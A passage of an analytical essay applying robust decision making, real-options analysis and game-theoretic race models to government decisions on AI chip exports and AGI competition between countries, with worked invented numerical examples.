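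The study was a proof of concept, and it isn't known whether it changed which weapons the Pentagon bought. The method doesn't seem to have become routine, since three years later Leftwich and colleagues were still trying to persuade the US Air Force that it improved on the methods then in use. At their workshop, Air Force participants doubted that good enough models existed and that the service had the staff to run them. Leftwich and colleagues advised beginning with one investment decision and a mostly qualitative analysis lasting 8 to 12 months, partly because models that could handle emerging technologies such as AI might not exist. A qualitative analysis can still show how a plan might fail, but it can't provide coverage, density or a count of futures.

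### Why not assign probabilities and maximise?

Under expected-utility theory, a decision maker should pick the strategy with the highest expected score, as the two ministries did in the toy case. Savage, who also devised the regret rule, proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising an expected score. On this view, a government that refuses to state its probabilities still has some, but no longer checks whether they make sense.

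The toy case shows how the refusal can lower the expected score. If a government tossed a coin between adoption-first and frontier-first, its expected score would be 6.5 in a slow takeoff and 5.5 in a fast one, compared with 6 and 5 for the mixed strategy. A supporter of the mixed strategy can reply that a government makes this choice once, and that the coin has a 50% chance of picking the wrong strategy, which would score 3 or 2.

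That is a good reason to be cautious, but expected-utility theory also allows for caution. Suppose each doubling of the score is worth the same to the government, so that going from 2 to 4 matters as much as going from 5 to 10. The mixed strategy, which is the safe middle course, then has the highest expected utility of the three if the probability of a fast takeoff is between about 36% and 54%.

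The theory doesn't provide a way to choose between the trade ministry's 10% and the defence ministry's 80%. Both lie outside that band, so the ministries still disagree. Weighting the two figures equally gives 45%, which favours the mixed strategy, but giving the defence ministry's figure two thirds of the weight favours frontier-first. The choice of strategy therefore depends on whose view of takeoff counts for more.

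Defenders of robust decision making do use probabilities, but they bring them in at the end, often as a range. In the toy case, with *p* again the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected regret is 7*p* for adoption-first, 7 × (1 − *p*) for frontier-first and 4 for the mixed strategy. The trade ministry would calculate these as 0.7, 6.3 and 4, and the defence ministry as 5.6, 1.4 and 4. Each ministry's preferred strategy is a serious mistake by the other's estimate, and the mixed strategy is the only one whose expected regret neither ministry puts above 4. That makes it a plausible compromise, though a ministry that was sure of its figure for *p* would have good reason to object.

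Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, demonstrates the method on carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. In the original study, analysts used a model with thirty uncertain inputs to compare taxes alone with a combination of taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures. Taxes alone did best if climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise the combination did better, and it was only slightly worse in the futures where taxes alone won. The analysts then mapped the probabilities at which each policy did better, so readers could find their own beliefs on the map and see how close they were to the border. Ordinary decision analysts also look for such break-even points, like the one-half in the toy case. But with thirty uncertain inputs, nobody can tell which probabilities matter to the choice until the model has been run.

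Another objection is to settling for "good enough". In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of RAND's method, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask why a decision maker who cares about robustness shouldn't still look for the best option. If two strategies meet the standard in every future but one always scores higher, a rule that only checks the standard gives no reason to prefer the better one, so it needs at least a tie-breaker.

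Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend the rule as a way of maximising the range of circumstances in which the outcome is satisfactory. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) apply a related idea to military budgets. They keep expected utility as the measure of success but ask how wrong the estimates could be before it fell below an acceptable level. They conclude that this approach will usually be better than maximising expected utility when the likelihood and outcome of war are extremely uncertain. It would also shift spending towards some kinds of defence and away from others. The case for it is strongest where there is a true minimum, such as the level of defence a country needs to survive. It is much weaker for export revenue, where a small shortfall does little harm.

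### Does the choice of futures hide a probability?

If analysts recommend a strategy because it succeeds in 90% of the runs, they seem to be treating each run as equally likely, even though counting successes involves no explicit probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this as their other main challenge. The method may seem sensible only because it relies on the kind of probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

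An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that takeoff could last anywhere from six months to twenty years, and that a strategy fails if takeoff lasts less than two years. If an analyst spreads the runs evenly over that range, about 8% fall below two years, so the strategy passes 92% of them. Another analyst spreads the runs evenly by ratio, with as many between six months and one year as between ten and twenty years. About 38% now fall below two years and the pass rate drops to 62%, although both analysts can say that they covered the whole range without favouring any part of it.

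The futures that analysts leave out matter even more. In the carbon tax study, analysts kept only futures in which the model reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 and new technologies spread no faster than the fastest rates on record. Those limits are reasonable for solar panels, but similar limits on AI could remove every fast takeoff before the first run, which would amount to giving fast takeoff a probability of zero.

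Institutions may narrow the range of scenarios for their own reasons. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes how the American armed services negotiate an approved set of planning scenarios. Once they agree, nobody wants to reopen the set, because a new scenario might make one service's programmes look bad. An interagency group on chip exports could easily behave the same way.

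Practitioners have several ways to limit the damage. They can include futures that match each party's view of the world, such as the defence ministry's fast takeoff and the trade ministry's slow one. They can also look for counter-examples. The carbon tax analysts' main conclusion rested on six of the thirty uncertain inputs, so they used an algorithm to search the others for futures that would overturn it. The algorithm ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. Practitioners can also rely less on counting runs. If an analyst reports that a plan fails when takeoff lasts less than two years, that result doesn't depend on how many runs have a takeoff that short. Savage's rule also ignores the number of runs, but it is very sensitive to whether the most extreme future is included.

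The objection therefore most weakens claims such as "robust in 90% of futures", which a government should not accept without asking how the analysts chose those futures. It matters much less for findings about the conditions in which a plan fails. But a government that knows those conditions still has to decide whether to pay for protection against them, and that requires someone to judge how likely they are. Bloom's 30% is an explicit judgement of this kind.

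Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret robust decision making. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* considers whether it is a new standard for what makes a decision right. It could instead be a working procedure for institutions. Expected utility could then still be the correct standard, and robust decision making would be a practical way for a divided agency to avoid its worst mistakes. That position seems easier to defend, but it makes the dispute depend on evidence about whether agencies that use the method make better decisions. Researchers have tested its charts and scenarios in only a few laboratory and field studies, which is not enough to answer that question.

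Lempert still favours ordinary decision analysis when uncertainties are small. He recommends robust decision making when they are large, the system is complex and there are many possible strategies to choose from. The last condition matters because if a minister can only approve or refuse a shipment, a search for the conditions of failure may reveal a serious weakness that the minister has no way to fix. The method also needs a model, and building one can cost more than many agencies can afford.

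## When is it worth paying to keep an export decision open?

A minister who can't change the terms of a chip shipment can usually still delay it. Real-options analysis estimates how much the ability to delay is worth, which economists call option value. A government should give up no more than this value, in lost sales or strained relations with other countries, to keep the choice open.

### Wild land and widget factories

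Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible choices, such as whether to develop a tract of wild land. Analysts commonly replaced the land's uncertain future benefits with their average, then compared the totals for developing and preserving it. This makes development look better than it is, because it ignores that an owner who waits may learn what the wilderness is worth before choosing. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, named this the "irreversibility effect".

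*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a short proof that waiting for the facts never lowers the later benefits a landowner can expect. Let *P* and *D* be the later benefits of preserving and developing the land. An owner who waits can expect E[max(*P*, *D*)], the average of whichever turns out better, while one who decides today can expect only max(E[*P*], E[*D*]), the better of the two averages. The first figure is never smaller, because choosing the better option afterwards can't do worse than choosing in advance. The result holds even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

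Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In Fisher's version of their example, a firm can pay a fixed cost for a factory that will make one widget a year forever. The price of widgets will rise or fall next year and then stay there. Under the usual test, the firm builds if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. But if the firm builds today, it gives up the chance to decide next year, once it knows the price, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the cost.

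A project therefore has to beat its cost by a margin. In the standard model, the project's value wanders like a share price, and the firm should invest only when

value = cost × *β*/(*β* − 1)

Here *β* is the positive root of ½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *μβ* − *r* = 0, where *σ* is the volatility of the value, *μ* its expected growth and *r* the discount rate. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 2.5%, the value must reach about 1.5 times the cost if volatility is 10% a year, and about 2.4 times if it is 30%. A fast takeoff would be more like a sudden jump than the continual fluctuation of a share price, so a two-outcome model suits chip exports better.

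### One chip sale, now or in a year

Suppose a government can approve a chip sale that it can never reverse. In this invented case, the sale gains 10 if takeoff is slow and loses 20 if it is fast, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%. If the government waits a year, it will learn which kind of takeoff is coming, but the sale will then gain only 7 if takeoff is slow.

| Choice | Slow takeoff (70%) | Fast takeoff (30%) | Expected value |
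|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Wait, learn, sell only if slow | 7 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, sell anyway | 7 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Never sell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the sale today because its expected value is above zero, but waiting has an expected value 3.9 higher. Waiting gives a 30% chance of avoiding a loss of 20, an expected gain of 6, and a 70% chance of giving up 3, an expected loss of 2.1. The size of the market doesn't affect this comparison: if the slow-takeoff gain were 100 today and 97 next year, waiting would still be better by 3.9. Officials debating timing should therefore focus more on how much of the market a year's delay would lose than on how big the market is.

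Waiting loses its advantage if the government learns nothing during the year. It would still face a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, and a sale would now have an expected value of −1.1. Its best choice would be to refuse and get nothing, which is worse than selling at once for 1. Waiting also loses its advantage if delay cuts the later gain below about 1.4, since 70% of 1.4 is roughly 1.

Being able to undo the sale has a similar effect. If the government could limit its loss in a fast takeoff to 7 by disabling the chips remotely, selling now would also be worth 4.9, and the government would have no reason to wait. If the probability of a fast takeoff is below about 13%, selling now is better even if the sale is irreversible.

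Real evidence about takeoff is less clear than this. Suppose the government gets a signal that is right with probability *a*, whichever takeoff is coming, and sells only if the signal points to a slow one. Waiting is then worth 10.9*a* − 6, which exceeds the value of selling now only if the signal is right more than 64% of the time. A government that relies on a weaker signal may do worse than one that commits early. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* reports a related result for companies, that greater uncertainty sometimes makes commitment more effective than flexibility.

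The calculation depends on the probability of a fast takeoff, which the trade and defence ministries of the earlier example can't agree on. But the option to wait makes their disagreement matter less. The trade ministry, which puts the probability at 10%, would value selling now at 7 and waiting at 6.3. The defence ministry, which puts it at 80%, would refuse to sell now but would value waiting at 1.4, which is better than never selling. Waiting is the defence ministry's first choice, and the trade ministry values it at only 0.7 less than selling now.

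Officials reading such estimates should check which quantity "option value" refers to. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) showed that Arrow and Fisher's measure is related to Dixit and Pindyck's but different from it, although Fisher had treated the two as the same. In the chip case, the information is worth 4.9 to a government that has already decided not to sell this year, because without it the government would end up with nothing. The advantage of waiting over the best choice available today is 3.9. A minister who treated 4.9 as the budget and gave up 4.5 to secure a delay would be left with 0.4, less than an immediate sale would have brought.

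### Refusing can be hard to undo too

We have so far treated only the sale as irreversible. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy has two irreversibilities. Money spent on cleaning up a power station can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but pollution can also last a very long time, which is a reason to act sooner.

In Pindyck's example, ending a source of pollution costs $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of harm a year, which after ten years will become either $10 or $30, with equal chances. Acting now has a net value of $0.5 billion, so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting ten years and then acting only if the harm is high is better by $87 million. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million.

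Chip exports have the same structure. Nobody can recall chips after delivery or model weights after publication. Refusing to sell can also be hard to reverse, because a customer who has trained engineers and written software for Huawei's chips may not come back when Washington lifts a ban. The government in the example should sell now if a year's refusal would do lasting damage of this kind worth more than 3.9, on top of the fall from 10 to 7. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that in environmental policy, economic irreversibility, which comes from sunk costs and political inflexibility, is often larger than environmental irreversibility. That may not hold for AI, where a fast takeoff could make a rival's gain permanent.

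Export instruments differ in how much a government can undo. They are listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse, except for refusal, which comes last.

| Instrument | What the government can still stop | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out computing power | Future use | Models the customer has already trained |
| Finance for foreign projects | Money not yet committed | Money already committed |
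| Chips delivered in batches | Later batches | Chips already delivered |
| Chips delivered all at once | Later sales and servicing | The whole shipment |
| Published model weights | Nothing | Every copy |
| Refusing a licence | The refusal itself, at any time | Customers who have moved to a rival's technology |

Refusing an export can have permanent commercial effects, but it can look like the cautious choice because it is the easiest export decision to reverse formally.

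Between selling everything and refusing, there are several ways to keep a choice open. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, list the kinds of option that companies hold, and these have counterparts in a sale to a data centre in the Gulf:

- Defer: hold the licence back until there is better evidence about takeoff.
- Stage: ship a fifth of the chips and decide on the rest after an inspection.
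- Expand: build the site with enough land and power for chips that the first licence doesn't cover.
- Switch: offer rented computing power in place of further chip deliveries.
- Abandon: end the programme and keep the chips that haven't shipped.

Each of these costs something. For example, the spare land and power may never be used for chips, and a customer who has to wait for an inspection will probably want a lower price.

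There is little evidence about how large option values are in public policy. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to spend a year learning more before committing was worth more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. If exports resemble the Costa Rican case, a government would gain more from finding out how chip sales to China affect Huawei than from refining its estimate of option value.

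### What can a government learn by waiting?

Delaying an export decision by a year is useful only if the government can learn what it needs to know about the sale in that time. AI companies will produce more evidence about the speed of takeoff whether or not a particular shipment goes ahead. But nobody can observe how well a Gulf buyer guards advanced chips until the buyer has some.

Economists who study AI adoption disagree partly because they make different assumptions about where information about its risks comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can learn about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. Gans (2024) considers harms that are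 hard to assess until people use AI in real markets, such as the replacement of workers. Slowing AI down would also slow learning about these harms. According to Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans's argument depends on whether society can withdraw the technology or repair the harm later.

Published model weights fail that test, but rented computing power mostly passes it. Gans's reasoning therefore supports renting to foreign customers first to learn about them.

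The case for waiting also depends on how quickly evidence arrives. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies this to the timing of climate policy, where waiting can be best if evidence comes quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action. Evidence about AI takeoff may come too slowly to justify waiting, because a fast takeoff and a slow one can look alike at first. A government that wanted proof of a fast takeoff before restricting exports could still be allowing chip exports for much of that takeoff.

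### Why the same theory supports different advice

Three recent works apply real-options reasoning to AI, and none is mainly about exports. Rinehart (2025) uses it in *The Value of Waiting*, an American Enterprise Institute essay, to argue against passing AI bills in a hurry. Rinehart answers the common complaint that technology moves faster than the law by arguing that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule should therefore be worth enough to compensate for the flexibility it uses up.

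Critics say AI is too dangerous and moves too fast for this. Rinehart answers that existing law covers much of the gap, and points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection and the power to recall products. Rinehart also thinks the federal government should address speculative risks, not rushed state laws, and that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them.

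The essay is persuasive about the damage done by bad laws, which are hard to repeal, but it says much less about harm that might become permanent while regulators wait. Detecting such harm is a weak substitute for preventing it if nobody can reverse it. Holding authority in reserve gives the government an option only if it can use that authority in time.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from that last problem. They agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid overregulating now, because regulators have a poor record of predicting technology. But they assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that it will need some government oversight, and that the institutions for this will take years to build. On these assumptions, a government that does nothing until the danger is obvious will have no good way to act.

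They therefore want governments to spend heavily on being ready. Their list includes:

- reports from AI companies to the government, and protection for whistleblowers;
- government testing of models;
- more expert staff than current rules require;
- rules that take effect only if a stated condition is met;
- better security for model weights.

The last item is a clear case of option value. A company can delay releasing a dangerous model if its weights are secure, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen them.

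Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on this. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would justify the spending. Real-options analysis also supports spending, but only up to a limit. In the chip example, raising the accuracy of the government's signal from 70% to 90% raises the value of waiting from 1.63 to 3.81, so the government should pay at most 2.18 for the inspectors and tests that achieve this. Larger stakes would raise the limit but not remove it, and different measures would still compete for the same experts.

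More options are not always better, because a later government may use them badly. Winter and Bullock partly accept this objection. They left a broad expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals because such powers could be abused, and they want elected officials to oversee the agencies that gain new authority. But they argue that reporting rules and safety tests are much harder to misuse.

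*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the theory to companies that buy AI. A company can deploy a system now, wait for better models, or run a small pilot. If it deploys now, it earns money at once but pays a cost it can't recover, and its system benefits only partly from later progress in AI. If it waits, it can adopt a better model later but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot costs money and earns little, but it builds skills the company can use later.

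In Tewari's model, a pilot beats waiting only if

cost of the pilot ≤ *δ* × E[extra profit from later deployment because of what the pilot taught]

where *δ* discounts future profit. Uncertainty alone is not enough to justify a pilot. If the company learns only how to use one model's current interface, the lesson may be worthless by the time it has to decide. In one numerical case, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the installed system could capture 80% of future progress instead of 20%, deploying now would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. The numbers are illustrations, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.

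The model also implies that faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment, because today's system will go out of date sooner. Foreign governments deciding whether to build on American technology could reason the same way. An American export programme might therefore win more customers by offering systems that are easy to upgrade than by offering larger subsidies for today's chips.

An exporting government can also apply Tewari's test to a pilot sale. Suppose it sells a fifth of the chips now and decides on the rest in a year, when it knows how fast takeoff will be. The immediate sale is worth 0.2 and the later decision 3.92, for a total of 4.12. That is 0.78 less than waiting to decide on all of them, so to be worthwhile the pilot must bring other benefits worth at least that much. It might keep the customer from going elsewhere, or show whether the buyer's security works. Tewari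 treats competition only as a cost of delay, so the model does not describe how a rival might respond.

These works disagree in large part because they treat different things as hard to undo: a bad law for Rinehart, lost preparation time for Winter and Bullock, and the cost of a full deployment for Tewari. They also expect to learn in different ways. Rinehart would watch where problems arise, Winter and Bullock would rely on government reporting and testing, and Tewari would use a company's own trials. Rinehart's main disagreement with Winter and Bullock is over a question of fact, whether governments could already respond well enough if AI became dangerous.

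Waiting can have opposite effects on exports. If a government delays a new chip control, chips can leave the country in the meantime, whereas if it delays granting a licence, they stay. An analyst therefore has to say which action would be irreversible before advising a government to delay it.

### Flexible plans that are not options

A gradual plan keeps options open only if the government can stop it partway, though officials may describe any gradual plan this way. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, warn that splitting a large payment into smaller ones doesn't create an option. In the chip example, selling a fifth now and the rest next year is worth 4.12 if the government can cancel the second delivery. If it has to deliver the rest whatever it learns, the plan is worth −0.68, which is worse than selling everything at once.

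A legal right to stop may not be enough, because organisations find it hard to abandon projects. Adner and Levinthal explain that although a trial can show that a project works, a bad result can't show that it never will. The project's managers can always ask for more time, more money or a different market, and they often have their own reasons to keep it going. With a financial option, by contrast, the market sets a clear price that the holder can't influence, and the contract has an expiry date.

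A staged chip sale could go wrong even if the government has the right to stop at every stage. If the first inspection finds that the buyer's security is poor, the officials who negotiated the deal might accept a promise of improvement and ship the second batch anyway. They might do the same a year later, and the buyer would end up with all the chips.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set the success criteria and deadline before a project starts, and to limit how far its managers can change its aims. For a chip sale, this would mean naming the security tests, the inspection date and the result that cancels the next batch. The drawback is that an organisation following such rules may abandon a project just as it discovers a better use for it. For instance, a buyer might fail the test for guarding chips but be a good customer for rented computing power. If the agreement provides for that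 switch from the start, the government can stop the chip deliveries without losing the customer.

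## Does waiting still pay when a rival can move first?

In the chip example, the government still had a customer after waiting a year. Suppose instead that Huawei has probability *q* of winning the customer for good during that year, leaving the government with nothing. Waiting is then worth 4.9 × (1 − *q*) and selling at once is worth 1, so waiting is still better unless *q* is above about 80%. If losing the customer also costs the government 5, because Huawei spends the revenue on better chips, that threshold falls to about 39%.

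This calculation treats *q* as a fixed feature of the market. But Huawei and the Chinese government decide how hard to compete, and their decision may depend on whether Washington has said it will wait. Economists study such situations with option games, in which each side holds a real option and one side's move changes the value of the other's option.

### How fear of coming second uses up option value

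Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out the basic logic of preemption in 1985, for two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If the firm that goes first does better, the other firm will want to move just before it, and the first will then want to move earlier still. The adoption date keeps getting earlier until leading and following are worth the same. Later economists, including Steven Grenadier in 2002 and Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort in 2003, combined such races with real options by making the payoff uncertain.

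Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considers two firms that could each pay a fixed cost to start research towards the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates randomly, like a share price. A firm that has started has a constant chance of making the discovery each year, and a discovery by one firm leaves the other with nothing. In the standard model of the last section, a lone investor facing 30% volatility waits until a project is worth about 2.4 times its cost. If discovery follows investment almost immediately, the first of Weeds's two firms invests as soon as the patent is worth what the research costs, so the ordinary cost-benefit test is correct again.

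When discovery takes longer, a firm has a reason to hold back, because investing first prompts its rival to invest sooner. Once the leader has invested, the rival could lose the patent at any time, so its option to delay is worth less. The leader's head start may then be too short to be worthwhile. If leading is never worth more than waiting together, both firms can hold back, and they wait even longer than a firm with no competitor would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end and everybody sprints. Joint waiting becomes more likely when the value of the prize is more volatile, when discovery is slower, or when firms discount the future more heavily.

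Joint waiting is never assured, though. Whenever it is an equilibrium, so that neither side gains by changing its plan alone, there is a second equilibrium in which one firm invests early only because it fears the other will. Weeds expects firms to settle on waiting because both do better that way, but two governments that distrust each other might not. A slow AI takeoff resembles slow discovery and leaves some room for joint waiting, while a fast one resembles the case where the margin disappears.

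### Tan's race with a shared catastrophe

The loser in Weeds's model loses only the money it spent on research. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a disaster that strikes both sides. Two countries are racing to deploy AGI, and deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise the system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and each country loses *D*. The expected payoffs are

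leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a country that holds back still suffers if the other's AGI goes wrong. It therefore cancels when the two payoffs are set equal. Leading and following are equally good when

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

and above that value each country prefers to lead, however large *D* is. In the following invented case, deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 80%, and the follower gets nothing.

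| Value of AGI above which... | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| the leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| the two countries together expect to gain | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". If *V* is 20 and *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead. Raising *D* to 1,000 makes both far worse off but leaves the gap at 6. Tan therefore expects a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, to do little by itself to slow the race. A warning shot could speed up the race if each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If each thinks its own is 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of leading when *D* is 100 grows from 6 to 16, and it grows further as *D* rises.

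One of the two remedies Tan proposes is liability. A country would post capital before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. A liability of 2*D*, twice the cost of global ruin, would make the leader wait until the value is high enough for the two countries together to expect a gain. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but a smaller sum would still help. In the example, a liability of 50 raises the value at which leading beats following from 12.5 to 25. The harder problem is that two sovereign states have no regulator above them to hold the money.

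The other remedy is a treaty that shares the prize. The follower's share would have to be 40% if *D* is 100 and about 49% if *D* is 1,000. With an equal split, neither country would have any reason to go first. But the winner would have to honour the treaty after gaining the power to ignore it.

### Does holding back really change nothing?

Tan's result depends on defining the follower as a country whose rival has already deployed. The equation leaves out the case in which neither country deploys, which is worth 0 to each and so is better than losing 14 or 20. If each country expected the other to hold back, neither would deploy when *V* is 20. Weeds compares leading with waiting together, but Tan assumes the rival will accelerate because the race has already begun.

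Tan's choice has some merit. If the value of AGI is likely to rise above 37.5, one country will eventually expect to gain by deploying, and fear of that moment could lead a country to deploy earlier. How much earlier depends on how quickly the value rises and how much safety research achieves in the meantime. The model doesn't show this because Tan leaves the pricing of the waiting option to later work.

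Tan's main comparison also assumes that the danger is the same whichever country deploys. Suppose instead that one country's holding back lets the other spend longer on safety, raising its chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%. With *V* at 20 and *D* at 100, the expected loss is then 10 from following and still 14 from leading, so holding back is better. Leading becomes better only when *V* is above 25, or above 137.5 if *D* is 1,000. A modest effect on the rival's behaviour is therefore enough to make the choice depend on the size of the catastrophe again. No one knows whether China or the United States would use the extra time this way.

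Tan points out that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of existential risk, as the model predicts. This is weak evidence for the model, because leaders who didn't believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

### Models in which restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries before either has committed itself. Each chooses a cautious or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 30%, a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

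| Its own choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 58 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 82 − *c* | 70 − *c* |

If *c* is below 12, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint caution. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 12, a country whose rival is cautious should be cautious too, and joint restraint is stable. The general condition for stable restraint is

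(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) < *c*

In the right-hand column, *c* appears in both rows and cancels, as *D* does in Tan's model, so a country facing an accelerating rival should accelerate too, however great the danger. The two models agree on how to respond to a racing rival but disagree on whether to assume that the rival is racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*.

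Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which countries invest round after round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is far off and, until it arrives, developing cautiously benefits a country more than cheating on a cautious rival. Two governments with long timelines might therefore keep an agreement that they would break if they expected AGI next year.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, though they think the results may also apply to countries. Risk comes only from developing the technology, not from using it, and a firm that stops cannot restart, so no new risk arises once both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends no later than the point where the extra profit from one more step no longer justifies the added risk, even for a firm whose rival has stopped.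 A firm that stops there can count on its rival to notice and stop as well.

Slow detection or distrust can remove this end point. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If their unit of time is a year, the two firms could still stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, because each firm would rather continue until it has seen the other stop. If news arrives faster than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An inspection scheme that is only moderately quick could therefore do harm where trust is low.

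In a second model, firms can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and that disaster is possible only while the leading system is ahead of it. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which they express as an equivalent constant rate of disaster:

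- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race;
- between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety research;
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine tenths. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If safety research moves at half speed, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a lead equal to three months' progress at full speed before its rival can react. In the middle range of danger, that lead can be enough to break the arrangement.

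The more hopeful models depend on a rival that can see restraint and respond to it. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint also reduces the danger. In Tan's model, a country that holds back is overtaken by a rival whose system is just as dangerous. The models may describe different stages of one race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would calm the race while both countries are far from AGI, but could set off a sprint when one of them gets close. If so, the two countries should try to agree on restraint early. None of these models uses numbers based on real data, so they are more useful for showing what restraint depends on than for predicting whether it will occur.

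### Frontier races and adoption races

The pressure to move first depends heavily on the follower's share, *S*. In the invented case above, leading beats following once AGI is worth 12.5 if the follower gets nothing, 31.25 if it gets 30%, and 62.5 if it gets 40%. Tan expects the share to be close to zero because the first AGI would dominate every field. That is plausible if takeoff is fast and model weights are well guarded, but much less so if takeoff is slow and Chinese laboratories can copy American models within months.

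Cheap copying may even favour the follower. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) find that both firms in an option game delay much longer when the second to enter a market pays less than the first. A government that expects rivals to copy its models cheaply therefore has less reason to rush spending on frontier AI, and more reason to spend on security first.

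In an adoption race, the advantage of moving first has to be judged separately for each customer. America may lose a Gulf state for years once it has built its data centres around Huawei's chips, but dozens of other countries will still be choosing suppliers. For most of them, an American sale next year is worth nearly as much as one today, unless Huawei can supply enough good chips in the meantime. So the argument that America must sell now or lose the market is strongest for a few large customers with a real alternative, and officials can check whether that alternative exists. Abraham and colleagues combine the gains from developing AGI with those from spreading it, but acknowledge that countries might pursue them as separate strategies. An export analysis needs to separate the two, since a government could reasonably hurry in one race and wait in the other.

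Export policy also affects how much a rival expects to get if it comes second. If Washington makes clear that it would deny China any benefit from American AGI, China has more reason to try to build AGI first. A believable promise of access would weaken that incentive, as Tan's prize-sharing treaty would. But selling China chips today is a risky way to make such a promise, because the chips also help China compete to build AGI first.

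### Putting the rival's response into the analysis

A stress test can go wrong even if it covers everything China might do. Suppose a Chinese crash programme would lower America's score for each of the three export strategies in the earlier toy case by 1 if takeoff is slow and by 5 if it is fast.
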